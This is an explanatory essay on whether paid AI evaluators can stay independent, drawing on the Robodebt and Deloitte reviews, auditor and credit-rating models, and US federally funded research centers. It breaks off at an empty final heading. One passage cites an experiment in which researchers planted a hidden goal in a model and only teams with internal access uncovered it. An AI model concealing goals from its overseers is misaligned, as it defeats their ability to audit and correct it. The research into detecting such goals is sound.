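# Can AI evaluators stay independent when the organization they assess is paying them?

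## What is evaluator capture, and when does the payer matter?

Evaluator capture is a lasting bias in an evaluator's questions, methods or findings toward the interests of whoever pays for the evaluation, whether or not anyone intends it. An evaluator here is a person or body that tests or reviews a system and reports on it to someone else. Capture is an old worry about auditors and inspectors, and it has come up again with artificial intelligence because the organizations that can afford to test an AI system, and can give outsiders access to it, are mostly the ones that built it or want to use it.

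Suppose a welfare ministry wants an AI system to pick out benefit claims for investigation. It hires a firm to test the system before launch, and will decide after receiving the report whether to hire the firm again. The firm's staff may be honest and good at their work, but they know that advising a year's delay could lose them the next contract.

The ministry here is both the sponsor (whoever pays for the evaluation) and the deploying agency (a public body that uses an AI system in its own work). The developer is the company that builds the system. Relying parties are those who act on the report without having paid for it, such as a legislature approving money for the launch or a claimant deciding whether to contest a decision. One body often holds several of these roles. A developer that pays for tests of its own model is also the sponsor, and a ministry that writes its own software can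 be developer, sponsor and deploying agency at once. An insurer or investor that starts paying for reports it used to get free also becomes a sponsor, with interests of its own.

A case similar to the ministry's happened in Australia in 2017, with an automated scheme known as Robodebt that used no AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and demanded repayment from people who could not rebut the apparent gap. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Albanese repeated in his statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

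The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the scheme's owner bought a review of it. In February 2017, amid public criticism, the Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC for A$853,859. PwC proposed an "independent review", but the work did not cover whether income averaging produced accurate debts. Most of PwC's team sat in the department's offices, close to the deputy secretary who supervised them and repeatedly sent back revisions to their slides. Late one evening she asked for a clear statement that the online approach was still right, "if it is PwC's view". A partner agreed 13 minutes later. On 28 April another partner asked in an email how far PwC was "selling the message" of the deputy secretary and how far it was presenting its own analysis. The same email raised the next phase of work, which the department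 ordered around 23 May.

PwC finished its report and collected its final payment but never delivered the report. The royal commission inferred that the head of the department had stopped the delivery. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later heard further evidence and thought it more likely that the deputy secretary had acted alone, fearing that someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom-of-information law. Crikey (2023) reported that, after the royal commission's findings came out, PwC said it would repay the full fee.

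### Capture, error, fraud and conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an evaluator's judgment, whether or not it does. Every evaluator whose client cares about the answer has one, so its presence proves little, as a second Australian review shows. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) put the contract at A$439,000. The department paid Deloitte and agreed the scope with it, much as in PwC's case. Deloitte still gave the department bad news, reporting that it could not give assurance that the system operated reliably or lawfully. The department published the finding, and ACOSS, the Australian Council of Social Service, immediately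 took it up.

The Deloitte review also illustrates honest, if careless, error. CFO Dive reported that it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI on the review. It issued a corrected statement in September 2025 and maintained that its findings stood. Errors of this sort damage a report without biasing it toward the client, and nothing suggests that the false citations favored the department.

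The National Anti-Corruption Commission established two deceptions in the Robodebt affair, and the victim of one was an evaluator. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that opened its own inquiry, determined in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy. The Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. More than two years passed before the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the scheme's income averaging broke social security law. The Ombudsman had no contract to lose, but it still cleared the scheme because the people under review controlled what it saw.

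Capture is harder to spot than any of these, because a captured evaluator's report may contain no false statements, and a favorable report may simply describe a good system. The evidence for capture is a pattern of more favorable findings when the assessed party pays or when a contract is about to expire. Detecting this pattern takes many reports, or an experiment that varies who pays.

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's judgment. The auditing standards of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, call this "independence of mind." Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no circumstances that cast doubt on the auditor's judgment. An auditor can have the first without the second. Deloitte, for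 example, seems to have kept its judgment on the main point even though its client had a stake in the answer. But outsiders can observe only the appearance, and they need a reason to trust a report before they know whether it was right. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, includes commenters' concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire.

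Under GAO's standards, when one party orders an audit of another, the auditor must be independent of the audited party, but the rule does not cover its relationship with the party that ordered the audit. A government department can therefore hire an auditor to check a contractor without breaching the standards. This makes sense when the department wants to catch a bad contractor. But once the department has committed itself to the contractor's AI system, the evaluation also tests the department's own decision, so an evaluator who depends on the department is no longer independent of what it is evaluating.

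### Who pays, and who can stop paying

The payer may be the agency deploying the AI, but often it is the developer. The US government relies on outside assessors to verify the security claims of cloud computing companies, and those companies pay the assessors (Dudley 2026, *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*). Several American bills, and a Connecticut law that sets up a pilot, would similarly have licensed private bodies certify AI developers, with the developers typically selecting and paying them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that the party judging the risk loses its own capital if it underestimates that risk. The leading AI companies also do much of their testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes 68% of the 519 evaluations in 75 public model reports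 as internal.

The most useful way to compare these funding arrangements is by who can cut off the money. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that selects the assessors. They consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to fund the assessments. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, want an evaluator that answers to Congress.

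| Who pays | Example | Who can end the income | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying agency | A ministry hires a firm to test a system it wants to launch | The agency, by not renewing | The agency may already have committed itself to the system |
| Developer | Cloud companies pay the assessors on whom US agencies rely | The developer, by hiring a rival evaluator | The client wants a pass |
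| Relying party | An insurer pays for a test before it covers a developer | The insurer | Harms outside the policy interest nobody |
| Pooled fund | Developers pay into a fund that selects and pays evaluators | The fund's managers, or the contributors together if payment is voluntary | Industry may dominate the fund's board |
| Legislature | GAO audits federal agencies for Congress | The legislature, through the budget | Agencies may withhold records |
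| Philanthropy | A foundation supports a nonprofit evaluator | The donor | The developer still grants or refuses access |

A recent GAO audit illustrates the legislature's row. GAO spent 18 months auditing the data practices of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, at six agencies. Four gave it incomplete information and two did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Two challenged its authority to investigate, and GAO could not establish how far DOGE's access to government systems had reached, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. None of the audited agencies could cut GAO's budget, but GAO still did not get all the information it needed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes access in its scale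 of auditor independence. The lowest level is self-review. Above that is a separate firm paid by the audited party, which is where most outside audits of algorithms now stand. The top level requires an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who also has enforceable rights of access.

The payer matters more when nobody else can check the work. If a relying party can rerun a test cheaply, a biased result will soon be exposed. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes assessments that state the facts behind their conclusions from assessments that turn private evidence into a public verdict. Readers of the second kind have to trust the assessor, so it matters to them who pays the assessor. Existing regulation seems to follow roughly this logic. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were most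 involved where information is sensitive, verification is costly, risk is uncertain and potential harm to third parties is high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the auditors. The comparison shows where governments have wanted independence, but it did not measure which regimes work better.

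### The six levers

A sponsor may have up to six means of influence over an evaluator: the choice of evaluator, renewal of the contract, the scope of the work, access to the system and its records, publication of the result, and later jobs for the evaluator's staff. GAO's standards treat most of these as threats to independence. They warn against relying too heavily on income from one client, job negotiations with the audited body, outside interference with scope or procedures, power to overrule the content of a report, and threats to replace the auditor over its conclusions.

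A payer can influence an evaluation before testing begins by choosing who does it. The head of the Australian department phoned a partner at PwC, a firm whose earlier work on another government system she knew. This is a sensible way to find a competent contractor, but firms known to be difficult may never get a call. The prospect of renewal can also influence evaluators, because they hope for further fees. PwC's partners were discussing such fees while they still had a report to finish.

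The scope of an evaluation can matter more than its findings. PwC's proposal listed the legal basis of the department's rules among the matters to review, but its work did not cover the accuracy of debts calculated by averaging. PwC could have done everything the department asked without testing the calculation at the center of the scheme.

AI evaluators depend on companies most for access, which gives those companies leverage over them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees and rely on companies' goodwill for anything more. Their level of access affects what they can find. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to uncover it. The teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question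 the model failed.

A sponsor that controls publication can withhold an evaluator's findings from the people who rely on them without changing the findings, as happened with PwC's report. The prospect of a later job can also influence individual assessors. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who later work for companies they evaluated, and about those who hold shares in an AI company because they used to work there.

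A single sponsor rarely controls everything an evaluator depends on. When a ministry buys an AI system from a company, the ministry controls the evaluator's fee, the renewal of its contract and usually whether its findings are published, while the company may control access to the model. A new payer takes over choosing the evaluator and renewing its contract, and often setting the scope of the evaluation. Control over access stays the same unless a law or contract changes it.

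### Why an agency is not an ordinary client

A company that sells a faulty product can lose customers to a competitor, which gives it some reason to pay for an honest test. A benefits office doesn't face that pressure because claimants have no other office to go to. If its system wrongly decides that claimants owe money, the office's accounts may even look better for a while.

An agency can also lawfully keep results secret. Dillingham and colleagues note that the bodies now positioned to test AI for the US government are all in the executive branch and that their evaluations are classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office has declined to produce key documents on the government's voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In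 Australia, the department worried about PwC's report but not its slides, because the slides went into a cabinet submission and were unlikely to become public.

A client's earlier promises can also matter. By the time PwC arrived, the government had already included the savings from Robodebt in its budget. In March 2017 a PwC partner wrote that officials expected a "significant shortfall" against their targets and seemed desperate to close it. An evaluator in that position is commenting on a commitment its client has made to ministers, so a bad result harms the client beyond the money spent on the software.

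Agencies do sometimes want the truth. The head of the Australian department wanted PwC to find problems and fix them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the slides presented the scheme's failings to the minister as fully as the unseen report would have, though the royal commission had earlier thought the report far more critical. If the later conclusion is right, PwC was reasonably candid with its client, but the public learned nothing. An evaluator can serve its sponsor well and still be useless to relying parties. The contract may even provide for this. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) is "solely for the use of the Australian Government" and disclaims any duty of care to others, although about 641,000 people a month were subject to the obligations the system enforces.

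### Three older arrangements

Evaluation of government AI has a short record, so much of the evidence on capture has to come from fields where evaluators have depended for decades on payers with a stake in the results.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a US research organization run by a contractor under a long-term agreement with one sponsoring agency. This makes FFRDCs the closest match for an evaluator whose main client is the government office it may have to criticize. Their history can show whether a long, secure relationship helps evaluators stay candid or makes them less so, but it shows little about evaluators that must compete for each contract.

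Credit rating agencies mostly use the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays for its rating. Defaults eventually show which ratings were too generous, so credit ratings are good evidence of what happens when the assessed party can shop for an assessor. The comparison is limited because AI evaluation has no outcome as clear as a default, and a public agency does not behave like a bond issuer.

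Notified bodies are organizations, usually private, that EU states authorize to certify products. Manufacturers choose and pay them, so their record shows how much official licensing helps when the client picks the certifier. That record is a weaker guide to cases where the client is the state, and to AI systems that companies update after the test, often without letting outside evaluators re-examine them.

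## How can payment bend a report without anyone lying?

Competent people disagree about many of the choices in an evaluation, such as which tests to run, how many failures make a pattern, and whether a weakness belongs in the summary or in an appendix. An evaluator who settles each of these in the client's favor can write a slanted report in which every sentence is true. Payment can lead to such a report because the evaluator wants the next contract or has come to see the evidence as the client does. A sponsor can also collect several honest reports and show only the most flattering one.

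### Renewal

Take an evaluator who has found a weakness in a system and could fairly call it either serious or manageable. Choosing the milder word, or shading the report, pays when

(f − a) × V > d × L

Here f is the chance that the client renews the contract after a favorable report, and a is the chance after an adverse one. V is the value of the future work, d is the chance that someone detects the shading, and L is what the evaluator would then lose.

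Suppose the client renews 90% of the time after a favorable report and 60% of the time after an adverse one, and the future work is worth $6 million. Shading an adverse report into a favorable one then gains the evaluator an average of 0.30 × $6 million, or $1.8 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and detection would cost the evaluator $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so shading is profitable. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, the expected loss is $2 million and the evaluator does better by reporting candidly. The break-even chance of detection is 18%.

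The figures are invented, but they describe a fairly tolerant client that rehires most of its critics and never threatens anybody. Its influence comes from the difference between the two renewal chances. A client that always renews, or never does, can't influence the evaluator through renewal, however large the contract. V also depends on the evaluator's other work options, so a firm with a waiting list loses little when one client leaves.

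Company auditors can gain from a favorable report by keeping the client and by winning other work from it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on US auditors, whom the managers of the audited company could hire and fire. Clients were more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. By 1999, consulting and other services brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits, and an auditor might underprice the audit to get that business. It was less clear whether these incentives changed audit opinions. Studies of consulting fees disagreed, and Moore and colleagues conceded that the evidence on hiring and firing was indirect.

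*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Such a company may earn very little from the ranking but a lot from the data contracts. Unpaid evaluators can have something to lose too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access to them. For an academic whose next few papers need that access, V can be large.

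### Selection

A sponsor can get a favorable report without influencing any evaluator. Suppose each honest evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe system, and the sponsor consults three of them but shows only the most favorable result. The sponsor fails to get a clearance only if all three find the problem, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the time. The other 66% or so of the time, the sponsor has a clearance to show.

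| Evaluators consulted | Chance that at least one clears the unsafe system | Chance that all of them clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

If the sponsor had to publish every report, three evaluators would protect the public far better than one, since all three would clear an unsafe system only 2.7% of the time. But if the sponsor can hide adverse reports, the three protect the public less well than one would, even though they make the same mistakes as before.

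This arithmetic assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, so that if one misses a flaw, the next is no more likely to miss it. If all three used the same tests and had the same blind spots, consulting three would give the sponsor the same 30% chance as consulting one. Real evaluators fall in between. Shared blind spots reduce what a sponsor gains by shopping around, but they also make a panel less useful to a sponsor who wants the truth. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* models this for AI auditors that run on the same underlying system. In its model, adding auditors eventually stops reducing the chance that all of them miss a fault.

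A reader who knew that the organization had consulted several evaluators and published the most favorable report could allow for that. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and each evaluator independently clears 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. If the organization consulted only one evaluator, a system that was cleared has a 25% chance of being unsafe. If it chose the best of three results, the chance is about 40%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two reports will still assume 25%.

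AI developers can choose among versions of a model as well as among evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Some of this selection is ordinary product development, since a company ought to release its best version. But every score includes some luck, and the highest of 27 scores probably includes a lot.

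The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used selection to explain why credit ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 crisis, even though bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. For most of that time, upgrades were more common than downgrades. In their 2009 model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, the issuer chooses which to publish, and investors fail to allow for the choice. The amount of inflation depends on how complex the asset is. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by getting a second rating. Their forecasts for a complicated security differ more, and the highest may be much too high.

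If forecasts follow a bell curve centered on the true value, the higher of two will be too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. Halving the disagreement between forecasts halves this bias. Evaluating an AI looks more like rating a complicated security than a simple one. Two laboratories that measure a radio's emissions should get almost the same number, but two teams looking for dangerous behavior in a language model will try different prompts and may disagree about what counts as dangerous.

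### When the evaluator can inflate too

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) allows rating agencies to lie, whereas Skreta and Veldkamp's agencies are honest. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability p. The agency receives a private signal, which is right with probability e, and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays the fee, φ, only if it publishes that rating. Some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value, while the rest understand the agency's incentives. If the agency gives a good rating against its own signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it ρ in future profits.

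An issuer has no use for a bad rating, so an honest bad report earns the agency nothing and a false good one earns it φ. Investors catch the agency only if the signal was right and the bad investment then defaults. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

φ > e × p × ρ

This has the same form as the renewal inequality, with an immediate fee instead of a future contract. If signals are right 80% of the time and bad investments default 25% of the time, the chance of detection is 20%.

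A rating agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors are trusting, because the others recognize the inflation. Agencies are therefore more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They are also more likely to do so for issuers who bring them large or repeated business. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

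In the model, one honest agency surprisingly produces more total benefit than two. Two agencies collect more information, but an issuer that receives one good report and one bad report can publish only the good one and sell to trusting investors at a price that drives the others away. Two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its reports. The advantage of a single honest agency also depends on a fairly large share of investors being trusting, because issuers would gain nothing by hiding a bad report if every investor saw through it.

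The rating agency inflates its ratings because the issuer pays only for a rating it likes, and the issuer shops among agencies because it can keep the ratings it dislikes unpublished. Bolton and colleagues find that charging the fee in advance would remove the agency's reason to inflate, but the issuer could still shop around.

The model may be too optimistic for AI. Its investors learn for certain after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption that Bolton and colleagues call "somewhat extreme." People who rely on an AI evaluation seldom get such proof. The model is realistic, though, in including investors who trust ratings, since they need not be foolish to do so. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a fund manager may gain little from checking a rating, or may work under rules that permit only highly rated investments. A procurement officer who needs a certificate before signing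 a contract is in much the same position.

### Motivated judgment

In both the renewal inequality and the model of Bolton and colleagues, the evaluator chooses to slant the report. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. In their theory of "moral seduction," professionals gradually move toward the client's view without noticing.

The drift begins with selective perception, in which people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinize contrary evidence more closely. Moore and colleagues cite research that found the same habits in professional auditors. The form of the job adds to the problem, because auditors approve or reject accounts that the client has drawn up, and people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. PwC's staff were in a similar position when the Robodebt official revised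 their slides.

Being lenient once then makes later leniency harder to avoid. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the violation is clear, and by the fourth the auditor and the client are hiding it together. Moore and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, not as documented history. They add that auditors have to justify their work mostly to clients and superiors whose wishes they already know, and that people tend to adjust their opinions to such an audience, often unconsciously.

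If the theory is right, penalties for fraud will have a limited effect, because evaluators believe their own reports. The theory would also explain why investigators find so little evidence of influence. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for a memo or email proving that consulting work had tainted an audit, and the industry's lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of a single case. One accountants' representative testified, quite possibly sincerely, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being."

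But an honest auditor would leave no incriminating memo either, so the theory has to be tested by experiment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that professional auditors' judgments modestly favored whoever they were told had hired them. It made no detectable difference whether the auditors made their own valuation before or after judging the client's accounting, which is some evidence against the idea that approving another person's proposal is what weakens judgment.

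In a reply to the 2006 article, Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. That may be true, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

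An evaluator's reputation is its main asset, and it would be foolish to risk it for one client. This is a good answer to much of the concern. In the renewal inequality, reputation makes L large. Cole and Cooley formalize the argument in *Rating Agencies*, with a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments of credit risk. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than payment by issuers. Some distortion remains even in their model, because the buyer of a rating doesn't have to disclose it.

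In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time. A trusted name makes an inflated rating worth buying, so an agency can build trust with accurate ratings and later profit from inflated ones.

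Reputation should work best when an evaluator has many clients and its mistakes soon become public. For example, a laboratory that tests phone chargers for 50 manufacturers doesn't depend much on any one of them, and a dangerous charger will overheat in customers' homes within months.

At the other extreme, an evaluator depends on one ministry's contracts, writes secret reports and tests for rare disasters. If an unsafe system has a 2% chance each year of causing a visible disaster, and investigators would trace half of such disasters back to a shaded report, the chance of detection over five years is just under 5%. With the earlier figures, the expected cost of shading is about $0.5 million, against a gain of $1.8 million. The loss on detection would have to exceed $37 million to make shading unprofitable on average, and a small firm may not have that much to lose.

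The pressure on an evaluator also depends on whose good opinion it needs. A company that must convince skeptical investors has reason to hire a strict evaluator. A ministry whose claimants cannot go elsewhere may prefer one that is easy to work with, in which case a reputation for strictness loses the evaluator contracts.

A firm's reputation may also matter less to the people who write its reports than to the firm itself. Moore and colleagues observe that a large accounting firm can survive the loss of a client, while an individual partner's career depends on keeping it. An adverse report brings that partner a certain loss now, while a lenient one brings only a possible loss later, and people facing that choice tend to risk the later loss. Firms can respond by reviewing reports internally. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group for this purpose, but the firm's leaders overruled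 its recommendations on Enron.

Concern for reputation can restrain AI evaluators in some areas but not in others. An evaluator that repeatedly inflated the coding scores of publicly available models would soon lose its audience, because anyone can rerun the tests. Outsiders can't rerun tests on a police force's system if the force keeps the system and the results private. Tests for catastrophic misuse are even harder to check, because years would probably pass without a catastrophe whether the evaluator was careful or careless. If something does go wrong, the evaluator can often say, perhaps truthfully, that the developer changed the model after the test or allowed too little access.

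Another weakness is that evaluators have few potential clients, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that AI assessors generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from these companies. The philanthropy could serve as the outside income that Mathis and colleagues consider necessary, but only if donors would notice a lax evaluator and stop giving.

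Some AI evaluators present reputation as a safeguard. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* says that the company uses no anonymous raters and that its experts' public standing makes "quiet capture" harder. This is partly right, because well-known experts who earn most of their income and esteem elsewhere have a lot to lose. But their standing is at risk only if outsiders can see their individual judgments and recognize the bad ones. Reputation also gives no protection against a client that publishes only the reports it likes.

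## How were federally funded research centers meant to stay independent of their sponsors?

Reputation restrains an evaluator least when it has one main client and works largely in secret, as many of the US government's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are designed to do. The government instead tried to protect their judgment by keeping them out of commercial business and promising them steady work for years at a time.

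The centers grew out of the Second World War. The American armed services had few research scientists, so civilian offices under the engineer Vannevar Bush contracted with universities and companies for work on problems such as radar and submarine hunting. After the war, most of the scientists wanted to return to their universities, but the services wanted to keep some of them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), prepared for Congress, explains why the services didn't hire them directly. Civil service pay and personnel rules put scientists off, and the Air Force expected trouble recruiting for any project that officers ran directly. Government employees might also find it hard to criticize equipment their own superiors had ordered.

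The Army Air Forces first tried a private company, giving Douglas Aircraft a $10 million contract in March 1946 to study intercontinental warfare under the name Project RAND. Other manufacturers were suspicious of a research group inside a competitor. Douglas was unhappy too, because it thought the government was denying it other contracts to look fair. In 1948 the project became the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit that started with money from the Ford Foundation. By then many people in industry and the Defense Department felt strongly that study centers should not be tied to a major company.

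The centers came to accept a standard set of limits. They could not make a profit, compete for federal work, take commercial clients or manufacture products. In return, they got long-term access to information from both government and industry. Because a center will never build a missile or bid against a missile company, the company can show the center its designs, and the government can trust the center's advice on which missile to buy. However, centers may charge a fee above their costs, which pays for equipment and a small amount of research of their own choosing, and some have bid for work from state or foreign governments.

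These limits all address a center's possible interest in what the government buys, but they don't remove its interest in pleasing the agency that pays it.

### Three kinds of center

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), counts 41 centers with 12 sponsoring or co-sponsoring agencies. The centers spent over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024. Their share of all federally funded research and development rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024. The totals by type below are added up from the report's list of centers.

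| Type | Main work | Example | Number | Federal research spending, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Developing and prototyping new technology | Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department | 26 | $27.1 billion |
| Study and analysis center | Advising on policy, strategy and alternatives | Project Air Force, which RAND runs | 10 | $0.9 billion |
| Systems engineering and integration center | Helping an agency specify, choose and test complex systems | The Aerospace Corporation's center for the Defense Department | 5 | $3.3 billion |

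The study and analysis centers are the most like hired evaluators, and they account for less than 3% of the funding. Systems engineering centers also evaluate, but they may help write the requirements for a system and later help check whether the system meets them, which means partly judging their own earlier advice. A laboratory can have a similar problem when its sponsor asks about a technology it helped invent.

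### The rules

For two decades the centers had no common rules. Each agency made its own arrangements. Agencies and centers even decided case by case who outside the agency could see a study.

In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated the government's science agencies, gave the centers their present name and a list of criteria. As Gallo summarizes them, a center had to:

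- carry out research and development, or manage it
- be a separate organization, or a separate unit of a larger one
- work under the direction of the federal government
- receive at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more
- use facilities that the government mostly owned or paid for
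- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000

Nothing on this list concerns objectivity or conflicts of interest. The list describes organizations that depend heavily on the government, and the 70% test made that dependence a condition of the status. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, reputation restrains rating agencies only when they have enough outside income. If the same is true of research centers, the 1967 criteria ruled out much of that restraint.

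The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a fuller policy letter in 1984. It kept the 70% test and added several conditions that bear on independence. A center had to operate in the public interest, free from organizational conflicts of interest. Its sponsor had to provide reasonable continuity of support. The government would monitor the results, but not so closely that it disrupted the work or lowered its quality. The letter also described centers' access to data, staff and facilities, which goes beyond what an ordinary contractor gets.

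In 1990 the government put these principles into section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The section required a center "to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence," but did not include a 70% test.

Under the regulation, an agency that wants a new center must first establish that no existing source can meet its need as effectively. It must also have enough in-house expertise to judge the center's work. The agency and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement of up to five years that sets out the center's purpose and bars the center from competing for federal contracts, except contracts to run such centers. The ban doesn't cover the center's parent organization.

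The agency can renew the agreement for up to five years at a time, but it must carry out a comprehensive review before each renewal. The reviewers ask whether the agency still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center is managed cost-effectively. They also assess how well the center has kept its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew the agreement.

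This review has a weakness as a protection for candor, because the agency judges the objectivity of people who may have criticized it. An agency head who disliked a report could call it biased, perhaps sincerely.

The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025. The interim text on the *FAR Overhaul* site moves the rules on centers to a new subpart, 35.4, and keeps the requirements described above. A line-by-line comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows mostly shorter sentences and new numbering. One rule became firmer. Centers now "must not" use their privileged access to compete with private companies, whereas the old text said only that it was "not the Government's intent" for them to do so. The Department of Energy (2025), which sponsors more centers than any other agency, has published its own copy of the rewritten part. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues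 Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts. The council in charge of the regulation proposed a permanent version of this part on 18 September 2026. Comments are due by 19 October, and the council gave no date for a final rule.

The rules protect a center's access to information far better than its control over its own work. The sponsor assigns the tasks. A center must fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor, but the subpart gives it no right to disclose its findings to anyone else. Under a general rule elsewhere in the same part, agencies should share research results with other government bodies and the private sector, subject to security and data protection, which leaves publication largely up to the agency.

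### Where the money comes from

Even with a long agreement, most centers don't get an annual sum from Congress to spend as they see fit. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that budget lines supplied less than a tenth of the Defense Department's funding for its centers. Most of the rest came from the budgets of the programs the centers worked on.

Suppose the Air Force asks a center to assess a new missile-warning satellite, and the satellite program pays for the assessment. If the center recommends cancelling the satellite, it is also recommending that one of its own sources of income end. Milder criticism might lead the program's manager to buy less analysis the next year. The sponsoring agreement means the center will probably still exist in five years, but it doesn't guarantee the center's satellite team another task. The team's leader has more to lose than the center does,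 as a partner in an accounting firm has more to lose than the firm.

A budget line would remove some of this pressure, because a program manager couldn't withhold money that Congress had set aside for the center. But the sponsor would still choose the questions, and Congress could cut that funding.

The pressure from any one program may be weaker than it looks, because the Defense Department's centers have been offered more work than they could accept. Congress limits how much the department can use them, originally through a ceiling on spending and now through a cap on staff time. Gallo cites department officials who said in 2018 that demand far exceeded the cap and that they had to postpone work to later years. A center that loses one program can therefore probably fill the time with other projects. Congress imposed these limits to control costs and the scope of the centers' work, but they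 may also make it easier for a center to risk displeasing a program manager.

These safeguards give less protection against the Defense Department as a whole. In fiscal 1994, the Aerospace Corporation received $363 million of its $379 million in funding from the department, and the Center for Naval Analyses received all of its $50 million from it. Replacement work for such a center would nearly always come from another office of the same department.

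Operators that run several centers are in a better position. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs six of the 41 centers, for sponsors that include the Defense, Homeland Security and Transportation departments. Its Defense Department center accounts for about 60% of the federal research spending at those six, based on figures in Gallo's list. MITRE could survive a dispute with one of the smaller sponsors, although staff at that sponsor's center might lose their jobs.

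### Does security buy candor?

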